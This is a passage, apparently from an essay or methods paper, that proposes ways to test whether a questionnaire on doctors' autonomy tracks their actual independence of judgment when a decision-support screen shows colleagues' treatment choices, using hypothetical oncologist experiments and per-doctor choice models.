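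Users' opinions should count for more on some other questions, such as which decisions doctors are glad to hand over and how many warnings they can tolerate in a shift. A designer cannot work out the answers from a principle. It would also be hard to justify ignoring what doctors say they want on the grounds of respecting their autonomy.

### Checking ratings against behaviour

A questionnaire on autonomy would be useful if users who scored higher also tended to judge more independently. Researchers could test this by giving it to users whose behaviour they have already measured.

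They would first need advice that is definitely wrong, which is hard to find when options involve a trade-off between values. The choice model offers a way round this. Suppose one treatment gives a 70% chance of survival with a quality of life of 60, and another gives 50% with a quality of life of 40. The first is better on both criteria, so no sensible weighting could favour the second. If the screen shows that 85% of colleagues would choose the second, a doctor who also chooses it has not compared the treatments.

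In a test, 120 oncologists might each judge 40 invented patients before and after seeing the percentage. For eight patients, the advice favours the treatment that is worse on both counts. Half of the oncologists, chosen at random, see only the percentage and must decide within 20 seconds. The others also see the weights and may take as long as they like. Afterwards, each oncologist fills in the questionnaire and explains three of their decisions to assessors who do not know which group the oncologist was in.

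Suppose that the hurried group sticks with a right answer despite wrong advice in 50% of cases, and the other group does so in 80%. If the hurried group also rates its autonomy lower, the questionnaire can detect at least a large difference in working conditions. If both groups rate themselves a 4, the questionnaire probably measures how comfortable people feel. The researchers should also compare oncologists within each group, where everyone has the same screen and the same amount of time. If the questionnaire is useful, those who catch more of the bad advice should still score higher.

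The number of participants also matters. With 11 people, the correlation between ratings and behaviour would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and few questionnaires predict behaviour that well. With 120, about 0.18 would be enough.

Rejecting a treatment that is worse in every respect is only a minimum requirement for autonomy. A doctor could catch all eight mistakes and still defer to her colleagues whenever survival and quality of life conflict, even though her own values should inform those decisions.

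Researchers could examine this by fitting the choice model to one doctor at a time. Suppose that before her hospital installs the system, a doctor's choices imply a weight of 0.03 for survival and 0.06 for quality of life. Her model gives an 18% chance that she would choose the intensive treatment for the woman with cancer, while the model of her colleagues gives 65%. A year later she judges a new set of invented patients without the system, and the model refitted to these choices gives 50%. Her priorities have moved a long way towards those of the group, and she may not have noticed.

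This test uses a choice model to infer people's priorities from their decisions. That is an advantage over asking people what they value, because their answers did not predict their decisions in the Dutch triage simulation. However, choices about invented patients may differ from choices about real ones. Thirty or so cases are also few for estimating how much weight one person gives each criterion, so researchers would need more cases or very few criteria. They would also need a comparison group of doctors at a hospital without the system, because doctors' priorities may change for other reasons.

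A change in her weights does not show that she has lost her autonomy. She may have seen several patients recover better than she expected, or a colleague may have persuaded her. The researchers would have to show her both sets of weights and ask what changed her mind. If she can explain it and stands by the new priorities, they are her own. If she is surprised and wants the old ones back, the system has probably been making part of her decisions for her, even if she rated her autonomy at 5 throughout the year.
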